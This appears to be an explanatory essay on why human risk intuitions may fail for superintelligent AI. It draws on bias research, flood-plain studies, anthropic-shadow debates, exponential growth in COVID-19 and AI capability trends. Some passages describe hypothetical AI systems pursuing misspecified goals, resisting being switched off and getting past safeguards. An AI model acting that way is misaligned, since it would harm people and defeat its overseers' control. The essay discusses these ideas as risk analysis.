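# Why intuitions about risk may fail for systems far more capable than humans

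## What risk intuition is, and why superhuman systems are said to defeat it

Risk intuition is a quick judgement, made without explicit calculation, of how likely or how bad a danger is. People rely on it to decide whether to cross a road, board an aircraft or worry about a cough, and it usually works well. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that it fails when the danger is an AI system far more capable than any human, because nobody has ever had to deal with one. Their critics reply that the fear of such systems is itself a bad intuition.

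Here, a superintelligent system means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. There is no agreement that one exists. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun responded by pointing out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. The proof was still unverified when Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that superintelligence was on its way. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, also covering the warning, called superintelligence hypothetical and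 said there was no accepted technical threshold for its arrival.

Designers can give a system a goal that differs from what they meant. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gives the example of a system that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system's matter into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and material, and harder to reach if somebody switches the system off, so a system able to outmanoeuvre people would have a reason to do so even if it bore them no malice. The worst outcome these writers consider is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably large and permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

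### How people judge a danger quickly

Working out the probability and size of a harm is laborious. People mostly answer an easier question instead and treat the answer as if it settled the hard one. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives the example of Julie, a student about to graduate who could read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her grade average, most people immediately think of a figure about as impressive as her early reading. They have judged how precocious she was, which is a poor guide to her grades, and they do not notice that they have answered a different question.

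People may judge how likely a danger is by answering an easier question, such as how readily they can think of examples (the availability heuristic), what the danger resembles, or how they feel about it as a whole. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) describes experiments on the last of these by Finucane and colleagues, who gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. Information that raised the perceived risk also lowered the perceived benefit, although it contained nothing about benefits, and information that lowered the perceived benefit raised the perceived risk. Time pressure made the effect much stronger. People seem to have based both judgments on a single good or bad feeling about the technology.

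The same easy questions are a poor guide to the risk from a superintelligent system. The only examples anyone can recall come from novels and films. People's feelings about the system will depend on what they already think of computers or the companies that make them. Their judgments will also differ depending on whether they think it resembles a tool, a clever human or a robot with a gun.

### When such judgements deserve trust

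Quick judgement can also be excellent. Klein had studied commanders of fire crews, who usually thought of a single course of action, imagined carrying it out, and needed no other. Nurses in a neonatal ward could pick out infants with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman had spent his career showing how often intuition goes wrong. He and Klein expected to disagree when they wrote their article, but found that they mostly agreed.

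Kahneman and Klein both explain skilled intuition as recognition. The expert has met so many similar situations that a cue in the present one calls up an answer from memory. This requires a regular environment, with stable links between the cues a person could notice and what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those links through long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. A regular environment can still be full of uncertainty. For example, Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as regular because good moves in them reliably improve the odds. They put long-term political forecasting near the bottom of the scale, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

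Risk from a superhuman system meets neither condition. There may well be regularities in how such systems would behave, but nobody has past cases to learn them from, and the systems' effects would depend on the same politics and economics that Tetlock's experts predicted poorly. Nobody has had any practice at judging this risk either. The most important feedback would be a disaster, which might happen only once and, in the worst case, leave nobody to learn from it.

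Experience with today's AI models may not fill the gap. It teaches people how weaker systems behave, but they disagree about whether those lessons hold for a system that could outwit its overseers. Kahneman and Klein describe a similar trap, which they call fractionated expertise. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will do well but have no skill in judging whether its shares are underpriced, and neither the analyst nor the client can easily see where the skill stops. An engineer who knows how to train a model may be in the same position when asked whether a far stronger one would be safe.

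Correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same to the person who has them, and confidence depends more on how coherent the information is than on how good it is. People who find the idea of an AI catastrophe absurd or obvious therefore can't judge whether they are right by how strongly they believe it.

### The argument in four steps

With these conditions in hand, the argument against trusting intuition here goes as follows.

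1. Risk intuition is reliable only where experience has tuned it.
2. Human experience contains only opponents of roughly human ability, and only disasters that humanity survived.
3. A superintelligent system lies outside that experience. The capability gap, meaning the difference in what two agents can achieve when they pursue conflicting aims, would be larger than any that people have faced from the weaker side, and a defeat might be final.
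4. Therefore risk intuition carries little evidence about how dangerous such a system would be.

Kahneman and Klein found, loosely put, that experience tunes intuition. Bostrom described what that experience contains in a 2002 paper, before most of the literature on AI risk existed. He lists dangerous animals, hostile tribes, poisonous food, Chernobyl, two world wars and the black plague as things people have had to cope with. Such things have happened many times, and cultures have learned to manage them by trial and error. But trial and error requires survivors, so people can't use it to learn how to manage a disaster that ends the species.

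The claim that superintelligent systems lie outside experience is easier to dispute. If AI grows more capable in small steps, people may learn as they go, because each generation of systems would be only a little less familiar than the last. This depends on how large the steps are and whether weaker systems fail in ways similar to stronger ones, which can't be settled by definition.

The conclusion also does not follow from the third step alone, because intuition sometimes extrapolates well. Someone who has only fallen off garden walls correctly judges that falling off a cliff would be worse. But Kahneman and Klein mention experienced firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding of the structural supports had suffered unexpected damage. The fire looked like their usual work, but their experience did not cover that damage. The argument requires superintelligence to be more like the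 skyscraper than the cliff. That is plausible, since a more capable opponent can do things the weaker side has not thought of, but it is an additional claim that needs its own evidence.

Even if every step of the argument holds, it shows that intuitions about the risk are unreliable, not that the risk is high. Kahneman and Klein note that intuitions that come from mental shortcuts deserve less trust than those that come from practice, but are not necessarily wrong. People may be too calm because nothing similar has happened before, or too alarmed because the danger is a dread risk, one that feels uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary. People tend to fear such risks more than their death tolls predict. The claim that the danger is great needs a separate argument, such as one from badly specified goals.

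The argument against intuition also applies to deliberate reasoning. Tetlock's experts were educated people making considered forecasts, and they still failed because their environment was too hard to predict. Where cues are weak, simple statistical formulas often do better than human judges, but Kahneman and Klein note that building such a formula takes a body of similar cases and a reliable measure of the outcome. Neither exists for superintelligence. A person who gives up intuition on this subject is therefore left with explicit reasoning that nobody has been able to check against results. Its one advantage is that others can inspect its steps, but it is otherwise open to the same objection.

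### Who made the argument

Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, made the fullest early version of the psychological case in his 2008 chapter. The chapter covers global catastrophes in general and describes many documented errors in judgment. Some, such as availability and hindsight bias, involve what people notice and remember. Others involve numbers. In scope neglect, people's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the size of a harm, and in the conjunction fallacy, they judge a detailed story more probable than the same story with fewer details.

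Alpert and Raiffa measured overconfidence by asking people to answer general-knowledge questions with a range that they were 98% sure contained the true value. About 20 answers in 1,000 should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Anchoring is the pull of an irrelevant starting number. In one experiment, a wheel of fortune stopped at 15 or 65 before people estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, and their median estimates were 25 and 45 respectively. Yudkowsky suspects that films affect people in the same way, but more powerfully, and he criticizes journalists who treat *The Terminator* as a historical precedent. He also uses a bystander experiment to explain why so few people act on remote dangers. In that experiment, 75% of people who were alone in a room that began to fill with smoke reported it, but only 10% did when two others, who were in on the experiment,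 ignored the smoke.

This evidence shows that people misjudge many things, but not that they misjudge AI, or in which direction. Yudkowsky noted that there were not yet any experiments on the psychology of existential risk in particular. When he first thought about future technologies, AI did not worry him at all, because he expected the largest benefits from it. His worries reversed only after long work on the details. He had also once put a 90% chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, a forecast he considered "complete gibberish" by 2008.

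The best part of the chapter may be its warning that learning about biases can make a reader more biased. In experiments on political arguments, Taber and Lodge found that the people who knew most about politics were more prone to bias, since they knew more that they could use against facts they disliked. A list of biases gives readers another way to dismiss such facts. Yudkowsky observes that any true idea that makes a person uncomfortable will look like an example of some psychological error. He advises readers to examine their own beliefs as hard as their opponents', and to find the factual mistake in an argument before attributing it to bias.

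A few years later Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the research institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, applied the list directly to AI in *Not Built to Think About AI*, a chapter of his book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*. He mainly argues that intuitions about superhuman AI probably come from fiction, which misleads because a good story needs a fight either side could win, whereas a film in which everyone suddenly died would not sell. He then describes several biases, nearly all of which, on his account, make people underestimate the danger. For example, people have never seen an AI wipe out mankind, so they think it unlikely, and they admire intelligence, so they expect an intelligent machine to be kind. The same biases can also make people overestimate the danger. Scenes of murderous machines come to mind very easily, and someone who dislikes technology companies will start from a bad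 feeling about AI rather than a good one. Muehlhauser does not pursue this, so he uses the list in the selective way Yudkowsky had warned against.

The best-known version of this argument is a June 2016 talk by the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016). He says at the start that his subject is "a failure of intuition". A forecast of famine would horrify his audience, he says, but death by science fiction is fun, and he admits that he can't summon the proper feeling either. His case rests on three assumptions: that intelligence is information processing in a physical system, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. He says the third is what makes intuitions about risk so unreliable, because people picture a scale of intelligence that runs from a chicken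 to the mathematician John von Neumann and stops there. Speed alone could take a machine beyond that range. If circuits run a million times faster than neurons, a machine no cleverer than a team of university researchers would do 20,000 years of their work in a week.

If all three assumptions hold, the result is a superintelligent system, but not necessarily a dangerous one. Harris argues for the danger by comparison with ants, which people do not hate but destroy whenever they want to put up a building. His complaint about intuition also differs from Yudkowsky's. He has already concluded by argument that the danger is grave, and he is troubled that he does not feel afraid. His lack of fear is a failure only if the conclusion is right, so it cannot be evidence for the conclusion. A commentary on the talk in Motherboard makes the same mistake. It observes that people fear terrorists more than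 heavy furniture, though the furniture is more likely to kill them, and then urges more worry about superintelligence. But the example shows people fearing terrorism too much, and it does not settle whether they fear AI too much or too little.

### Testing intuition on other cases

Nobody can check risk intuition against an actual superintelligent system, so the evidence has to come from cases in which people judged something else beyond their experience. For each case, we need to know what intuition led people to expect, what actually happened or what researchers measured, and how much of the result carries over from a river, a virus or a chess program to a system that outdoes people at nearly everything. We have to judge what people expected from what they said and did at the time, because knowing the outcome distorts judgement. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, Kamin and Rachlinski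 gave one group only the facts that a city had before a flood, and 76% thought the flood too unlikely to call for precautions. Another group also knew that the flood had occurred, and 57% of them found the city negligent. Explicitly telling people to avoid hindsight made practically no difference.

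## Flood plains: judging disasters larger than any on record

People who live beside a river know its ordinary floods but have usually not seen the worst flood it can produce. In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates published *Hazard and Choice Perception in Flood Plain Management*, a study of LaFollette, Tennessee, which had a major flood in 1950, and five other American towns. He used a questionnaire to ask homeowners, landlords and business owners on the flood plain what flooding they expected and what they had done about it.

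Most people in LaFollette saw the 1950 flood as one of a series, although some believed that dredging the creek had ended the danger. But they had trouble judging how large a flood could be. "Men on flood plains appear to be very much prisoners of their experience", Kates wrote in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. Recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses people thought they should worry about. Someone with such a limit can still admit, if asked, that a larger flood is possible.

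Neither education nor length of residence was clearly linked to whether people expected more floods. People who had been flooded repeatedly were better prepared, because experience had taught them to cope with the kind of flood they kept having. In Aurora, Indiana, most people were sure that more floods would come, and they had installed pumps and valves and moved their goods to higher levels. In Watkins Glen, New York, people thought a flood unlikely and had done little or nothing.

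Dams and levees give people fewer floods to learn from. Kates found that 25 years of federal flood control had not reduced average flood damage. Flood control protected existing property but also encouraged people to put more property on the flood plain. In 1978 Ian Burton, Kates and Gilbert White reported that people took fewer precautions once a dam or levee had made floods less frequent. According to Yudkowsky's summary, each remaining flood then did so much more damage that average yearly damage rose.

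Suppose a river floods a town every five years and does $1 million of damage each time, or $200,000 a year on average. The town then builds a levee that stops every flood except one that comes about once a century, and fills the land behind it with houses. If that flood does $50 million of damage, the average rises to $500,000 a year, even though the levee will have seemed a complete success for most of the century.

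Rising damage doesn't prove that people misjudged the river, since a town might knowingly accept a rare disaster in exchange for flat, convenient land. Yudkowsky notes that people also turn down flood insurance, even when subsidies bring the price far below the average loss it would cover. That is harder to explain as a deliberate trade, though some of them may be counting on government relief.

### What thirty dry years can teach

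If a flood of a certain size has a 1% chance of happening in any year, the chance of going 30 years without one is 0.99^30, or about 74%. If the yearly chance is only 0.1%, the figure is about 97%. Thirty years without such a flood are therefore likely in both cases, and a resident who has lived through them can barely tell whether the river floods badly once a century or once in a thousand years. Asking the neighbours helps little, because they have been watching the same river.

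Psychologists have studied a similar problem in the laboratory. They contrast decisions from description, in which people are told the possible outcomes and their probabilities, with decisions from experience, in which people know only the outcomes they have sampled. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the difference with a childhood vaccine. Parents who look up the side effects read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure. Their doctor can read the same figure, but has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen one have a seizure.

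The experimenters gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between two gambles, for small sums of real money. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two buttons on a screen and could press either as often as they liked, seeing a randomly drawn outcome each time, before choosing which gamble to play for real.

One choice resembled deciding whether to protect a house against floods. Students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average (a loss of 3.2 points). Only 36% of the students who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had sampled the outcomes. With a rare prize, the gap reversed. Given a choice between a certain 3 points and a 10% chance of winning 32, 48% of those who read the odds gambled, compared with only 20% of those who sampled. Across all six problems, the groups differed by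 an average of 36 percentage points. People chose as if they gave rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they sampled.

This happened largely because the students stopped early. They made a median of 15 draws per problem, or about seven from each button. An outcome with a 10% chance per draw has a 0.9^7, or about 48%, chance of not appearing in seven draws. In the problem with the rare prize, 18 of the 25 students never saw the prize. That is more than the calculation suggests, partly because some students drew fewer than seven times.

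The outcomes students happened to see greatly affected their choices. In the problem with the rare loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, while only 6 of the other 13 did. Recent outcomes also mattered more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices and the first half 59%, which fits what Kates said about the influence of recent floods.

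Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain how people treat rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe a 2006 argument by Fox and Hadar that people choose as they do because they have seen too few rare events, and reply that this doesn't explain everything. In a 2018 meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices, Dirk Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap between choices based on experience and choices based on descriptions, but that a gap remained even when sampling error was almost absent. Small samples are enough to explain how people judge a flood that nobody in their town has ever seen.

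People can worry too little about a danger they have only read about. Elke Weber, one of Hertwig's co-authors, argued in 2006 that global warming is an example. People take precautions when they feel worried, and statistics about a delayed, abstract danger rarely worry them. Her argument is compatible with the experiment, because the students had exact odds in front of them and had to choose, while someone reading about the climate can stop without deciding anything.

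### Examples from the news

People with no experience of a danger may use the availability heuristic, judging it by examples they have heard about. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied how people estimate the number of deaths from various causes, 41 of them in one study. Participants overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. By Yudkowsky's account, they thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many, and they wrongly thought homicide killed more people than diabetes or stomach cancer. Participants could not avoid the likely sources of bias, such as how memorable a cause of death was, even when told to.

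To explain people's errors, Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic counted reports of deaths in two newspapers in 1979. The errors had correlations of 0.85 and 0.89 with the papers' selective reporting, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a passage quoted on the website *Charting Death*, they note that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicide, yet the papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide. FlowingData's *mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025), which uses Our World in Data's count of articles from three American news outlets, reports that coverage was still lopsided in 2023. Homicide and drug overdoses got far more attention than their death tolls would suggest, while heart disease and cancer got less.

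The correlations don't show that newspapers caused the errors, because editors may print what readers already find frightening. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) goes further, arguing that the bias lies in the media rather than in people's minds. If so, the famous example of the availability heuristic is weaker than textbooks suggest.

The findings on flood plains and death estimates suggest opposite errors in how people judge AI risk. Residents of a flood plain gave too little thought to a disaster they had never seen, while Lichtenstein's participants overestimated rare deaths they had heard a lot about. An AI catastrophe fits both cases, since nobody has seen one but almost everybody has come across one in fiction.

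### When nobody is left to remember

A large flood usually leaves survivors who can warn the next generation. Human extinction would leave none, and Yudkowsky suggests that people may therefore underestimate its risk. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the problem affects scientific estimates as well as memory. Scientists estimate the rate of natural catastrophes from traces such as craters and volcanic ash, but they can do so only on a planet where their ancestors survived. The "anthropic shadow" is the part of history that nobody could observe because its events would have prevented observers from existing.

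Their simplest model has one period of history, in which a huge volcanic eruption occurs with probability P. If it does, humanity survives with probability Q. Suppose P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. About 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. Together with the 500 quiet planets, that makes 550 planets with people on them, of which only 50 have an eruption in their past. Using Bayes's theorem, the chance of an eruption given that people exist is

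PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11.

The true chance was one in two, 5.5 times as high. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

They apply this to a well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had pointed out that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years, with more energy than any accelerator then foreseeable could produce, without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this should not reassure anyone, because if cosmic rays had destroyed the Earth, no physicists would be here to make the argument.

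The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this is a mistake. In the model, the factor of 5.5 compares the true chance with what survivors should expect to find in their past if they already know that chance. Scientists instead have to infer the chance from the record, so they must also account for their own survival, which would be very unlikely over a long period if deadly eruptions were common. In his analysis the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true rate if the record is long enough.

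We can check this with the same numbers. Suppose a planet has had one eruption in 11 periods, and people survived it. That history would have a probability of about 0.05% if the chance of an eruption in each period were one in two, and about 4% if the chance were one in 11. The record therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about 70, even though survivors could never have found a fatal eruption in their past.

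Thomas also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, a Martian who is in no danger from Earth's volcanoes. Only Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended. But both know about the same past eruptions and life's long survival, so Thomas sees no reason for their estimates to differ. If no fatal eruption has ever happened, both should think the rate is low, just as someone who sees a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row should think heads is unlikely.

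Thomas seems to be right about the model, although he acknowledges that his full analysis depends on disputed questions about what people can infer from their own existence. Others have also rejected the anthropic shadow. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay from 2022, defends the simple historical estimate but calls its conclusion extremely uncertain. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* tests the idea on the Cold War using two rival theories of how to reason from one's own existence.

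### A hazard with no past

The dispute matters less for AI than for natural hazards. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated that, if natural extinction risk has been constant, humanity's 200,000 years of survival are about a million times more likely with a yearly risk of one in 100 million than with one of seven in 100,000. Thomas argues that this result needs no correction for the anthropic shadow. If that is right, human survival is excellent evidence that the risk from asteroids and volcanoes is low, but it is no evidence about superintelligent systems, which did not exist during that time. Ćirković and colleagues restrict their argument mainly to natural hazards, and Thomas notes that there is little to go on when a catastrophe would come from a new technology. Hut and Rees could appeal to cosmic rays as a natural version of the accelerator, but there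 is no known natural version of superintelligence.

The lack of any past AI catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that such a system would be safe. It is not evidence of danger either, since a harmless technology would also have caused no catastrophes before anybody built it. Humanity's survival of every other new technology is some evidence of safety, and if Thomas is right, it can't be dismissed just because only survivors are around to cite it. The strength of that evidence depends on whether earlier machines are a good comparison for one that could outwit the people in charge of it.

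The experience with levees may carry over more directly. If developers fix the small, frequent failures of AI systems, people will see fewer of them and may trust the systems with more important work, so a rare failure would do more harm. This is only an analogy, and fixing small failures may also prevent large ones. But a long run without accidents would fit either possibility, as it does for a town behind a levee.

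People on flood plains can also check their memories against physical evidence. Old floods leave silt and high-water marks, and gauges record the river's height. Engineers can use these records to estimate the size of a flood that no living person has seen, and governments can act on the estimate even if residents feel safe. The United States, for example, requires flood insurance for property bought with a government-backed mortgage in a high-risk flood area. There would be no such record for a superintelligent system before it was built. Researchers can test weaker systems, but this is like measuring only a river's small floods.

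## The first weeks of COVID-19: judging something that keeps doubling

Old flood records remain useful because a river's severe floods recur at roughly the same rate. But while an epidemic is growing, the numbers people have already seen are much smaller than the ones to come. During March 2020, the number of infections in the United States rose from a few dozen to 200,000. Late that month, one in four Americans still opposed social distancing, according to *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020).

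A quantity grows exponentially if it increases by the same factor in every equal period, so it always takes the same time to double. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate such quantities, often by projecting their growth in a straight line.

### Guessing the next numbers in a series

In 1975, William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the best-known experiments on the bias. Teichman and Zamir (2022) describe the method in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*. Participants saw an index of air pollution for 1970 to 1974, either as a graph or as the numbers 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Some had to predict the 1979 figure by intuition. Others had to say when pollution would reach 25,000 if nobody intervened.

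Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the series reaches about 22,000 in 1979. In some versions of the experiment, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. They did no better with the graph, or when they estimated every year up to 1979 instead of only 1979.

People may not have been extending a straight line through the last two numbers, which would give 613. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, report that the 1975 answers fitted a model in which people multiply, but by far too small a factor. They typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent, which here means multiplying by about 1.2 a year instead of 2.7. Starting from 148, that gives only about 400 by 1979, even less than the straight line. When other researchers asked people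 to describe their thinking, about a third said they had multiplied the growth per period by the number of periods, which is the straight-line method. Some did the same and then added a bit extra, and others guessed.

In 2022, Hanjo Hamann pointed out flaws in the 1975 experiment. The five numbers do not form an exact exponential series, and air pollution need not grow exponentially. A participant might reasonably have doubted that pollution could rise 150-fold in five years, but the experimenters would have counted the resulting low answer as a mistake. Teichman and Zamir accept the criticism but reply that it does not affect the many later experiments. Some of those tell people the growth rate, as a bank does with compound interest, so there is only one right answer.

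The later experiments also show that the bias is hard to correct. Offering people up to $75 for accuracy didn't help, and neither did letting them use calculators or spreadsheets. Advanced students of economics and business did better than other students but still guessed too low. Practice with quick feedback did help. People who made 100 predictions of the next number in a series, and saw the right answer after each one, became very accurate. Israelis, who had lived through hyperinflation, estimated the effects of inflation better than Canadians did. Both results are expected under Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition. Few people in early 2020 had had any such practice with a pandemic.

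### What people thought the virus was doing

Lammers and colleagues ran three experiments in the second half of March 2020 with Americans recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment had more than 500 participants, according to a summary by TherapyToronto. In the first, people guessed the total number of American cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in almost a straight line. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and people underestimated growth over the period by 45.7%.

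People who overestimated the early case numbers misunderstood how the virus was spreading and were not simply playing it down. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which Lammers and colleagues connect with President Trump's remarks about how few cases there were. But participants were estimating numbers from the recent past, so some may have been wrong because they hadn't followed the news, rather than because they couldn't extrapolate.

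The second experiment tested a correction. Before guessing, half the participants read three sentences saying that many people wrongly imagine the number of patients growing at a constant pace, and that the number in America was doubling every three days. Their guesses were closer to the true curve, and they supported social distancing more than the others. Because the sentences contained both a warning and a fact, it's hard to know which caused these effects.

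The third experiment dealt with this by telling all participants the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. They then estimated the number 15 days ahead, after five doublings, when it would be 32 times its starting value. Half the participants estimated the final figure directly, while the other half first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, and its members were more willing to support distancing and a lockdown.

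Intermediate guesses had not helped in 1975. Lammers and colleagues suggest that they helped this time because people were readier to learn about a danger that affected them personally. The steps were also easier, since each covered one doubling time and participants only had to double the previous number. The effects on support were probably not due to chance (the P values were 0.019 and 0.024), but the article does not give their size, and people who expressed support in a survey may not have stayed at home.

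In the same month, Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, gave a similar problem to 227 people, nearly all of them students at Swiss universities. An imaginary country has 974 cases. One group was told that cases were growing by 26% a day, and the other that they were doubling every three days. Both describe the same growth, which leads to about a million cases after 30 days. The median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second. With slower growth, of 9% a day or a doubling every eight days, the correct answer was about 13,000 and the medians were 5,000 and 15,000. The median answer from people given the doubling time was therefore slightly too high for slow growth, but about three-quarters too low for fast growth.

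Most of these students knew about the bias but still guessed too low themselves. When asked about the other participants, 83% of the first group and 91% of the second thought most had guessed too low. Slowing the spread from the fast rate to the slow one would have spared the country about 985,000 cases, and the students greatly underestimated this number too. Someone who makes this mistake will think that a precaution is hardly worth taking.

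People can judge exponential growth better when it is plotted on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, found that people extend straight lines accurately. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that people estimated epidemic growth much better on a logarithmic scale than on an ordinary one. Exponential growth is therefore an unusual case in which researchers know which way intuition errs and have a simple way to improve it, because they can calculate the right answer as long as the growth continues at a known rate.

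### How the bias applies to AI

Some measures of AI also grow exponentially. The best known is the time horizon used by METR, a research organization that tests AI models. METR measures how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results and finds the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. A model with a horizon of one hour can do about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though it may finish them in minutes.

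Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and the horizon doubles every four months. After 24 months it will have doubled six times, to 64 hours. Someone who draws a straight line through the first two points, one hour at the start and two hours after four months, will expect only 7 hours. Someone who knows the growth is exponential but thinks the doubling time is seven months will expect about 11 hours, which is nearly as far off.

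Published doubling times differ by more than this. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave about 196 days for the period since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Over two years, the first would turn one hour into about 13 hours, and the second into nearly 300. A correction METR made in March 2026 lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so 89 days is probably a little too short. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), measuring the horizon at a stricter 80% success rate, and Anthropic gave a similar figure in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

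The latest points on the curve are also the least certain, which makes them a weak basis for extending it. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model starts to fail, testers need enough tasks that it fails. If it completes nearly all of them, they can tell that its horizon is long but not how long.

The same progress looks steady on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which the research institute calculates by combining the results of many tests into a single score, though critics dispute whether intelligence is a single quantity. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. If the time horizon doubles every four months, each doubling corresponds to about five points on the index. People who agree about what the models can do could therefore describe their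 progress as either explosive or steady, depending on the measure. Intuition that expects growth to follow a straight line would work well for the index but badly for the time horizon.

Neither scale measures danger, so any claim about danger needs a separate argument. In an epidemic, a rise in cases is a rise in harm, because every case is a sick person. But a model that can do 64-hour tasks instead of one-hour tasks is not necessarily 64 times as dangerous, and it might be no more dangerous if its owners can control it. A small improvement could also matter a great deal if it lets a system get past a safeguard that stopped all earlier ones.

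Writers on AI risk sometimes cite people's poor grasp of exponential growth without establishing that AI will keep advancing exponentially. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, suggest that an exponential advance in AI may become a major peril, and recall Professor Bartlett's remark that humanity's greatest weakness is its inability to understand the exponential function. That weakness could explain why people would fail to notice such an advance, but it isn't evidence that the advance will continue or would be dangerous. They are more careful elsewhere, where they say that regulation shapes technical progress and that nobody has yet confirmed the idea of an intelligence explosion.

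### Does AI resemble the virus in February 2020?

In 2026 the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer published *Something Big Is Happening*, a warning about AI that spread widely online. It opens by comparing the present to February 2020, when most people saw few COVID-19 cases and carried on as usual. Within weeks their lives had changed. If the comparison holds, people who judge AI by its present effects are making the same mistake.

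When something keeps doubling, a low number today is poor evidence that the number will be low next month. In a well-known puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. It covers half the lake on day 47, though many people guess day 24. On day 41 it covers less than 1% of the lake, and a visitor could easily think it harmless.

The lily pads also stop growing on day 48, because there is no more lake. Wagenaar and Timmers ran an experiment of this kind in 1979, with duckweed spreading over a pond on a computer screen. Teichman and Zamir draw from it a second consequence of the bias: people who underestimate the growth also overestimate how long it will take to reach its limit. Epidemics have limits too, since a virus runs out of people it can infect. In the simplest model of such growth, the logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is

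r(1 − N/K),

where r is the initial rate, N the present number and K the ceiling. When N is 1% of K, growth is still at 99% of its initial rate, so observers who have only the early figures can hardly tell a curve with a ceiling from one without. Schonger and Sele note that a logistic model may suit most such processes better in the long run.

Exponential forecasts can badly overshoot, as the early pandemic shows. If 200,000 infections at the end of March had kept doubling every three days, they would have exceeded the population of the United States by early May. But only about a third of Americans had been infected when mass vaccination began in December, according to a New York Times essay reported by the Romanian outlet Antena 3. In discussing Shumer's comparison, the essay notes that people remember the rapid growth of the first weeks and forget how soon it ended.

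The doubling ended partly because people acted. By February 2020, China had imposed lockdowns, the United States had restricted travel, and American researchers had designed a vaccine. Later measures slowed the spread. A forecast of what will happen if nobody acts may turn out wrong because people believed it and acted, in which case the warning will have worked. The same could happen with AI if governments or companies slow it down.

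The choice of February 2020 also makes the conclusion look more certain than it is, because people remember that month for the pandemic that followed. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* mentions districts of Liberia and Sierra Leone where Ebola cases grew almost exponentially, and those outbreaks ended without becoming a pandemic. Someone judging a new outbreak from its first few weeks would need to consider both kinds of case, even though COVID-19 comes to mind most easily.

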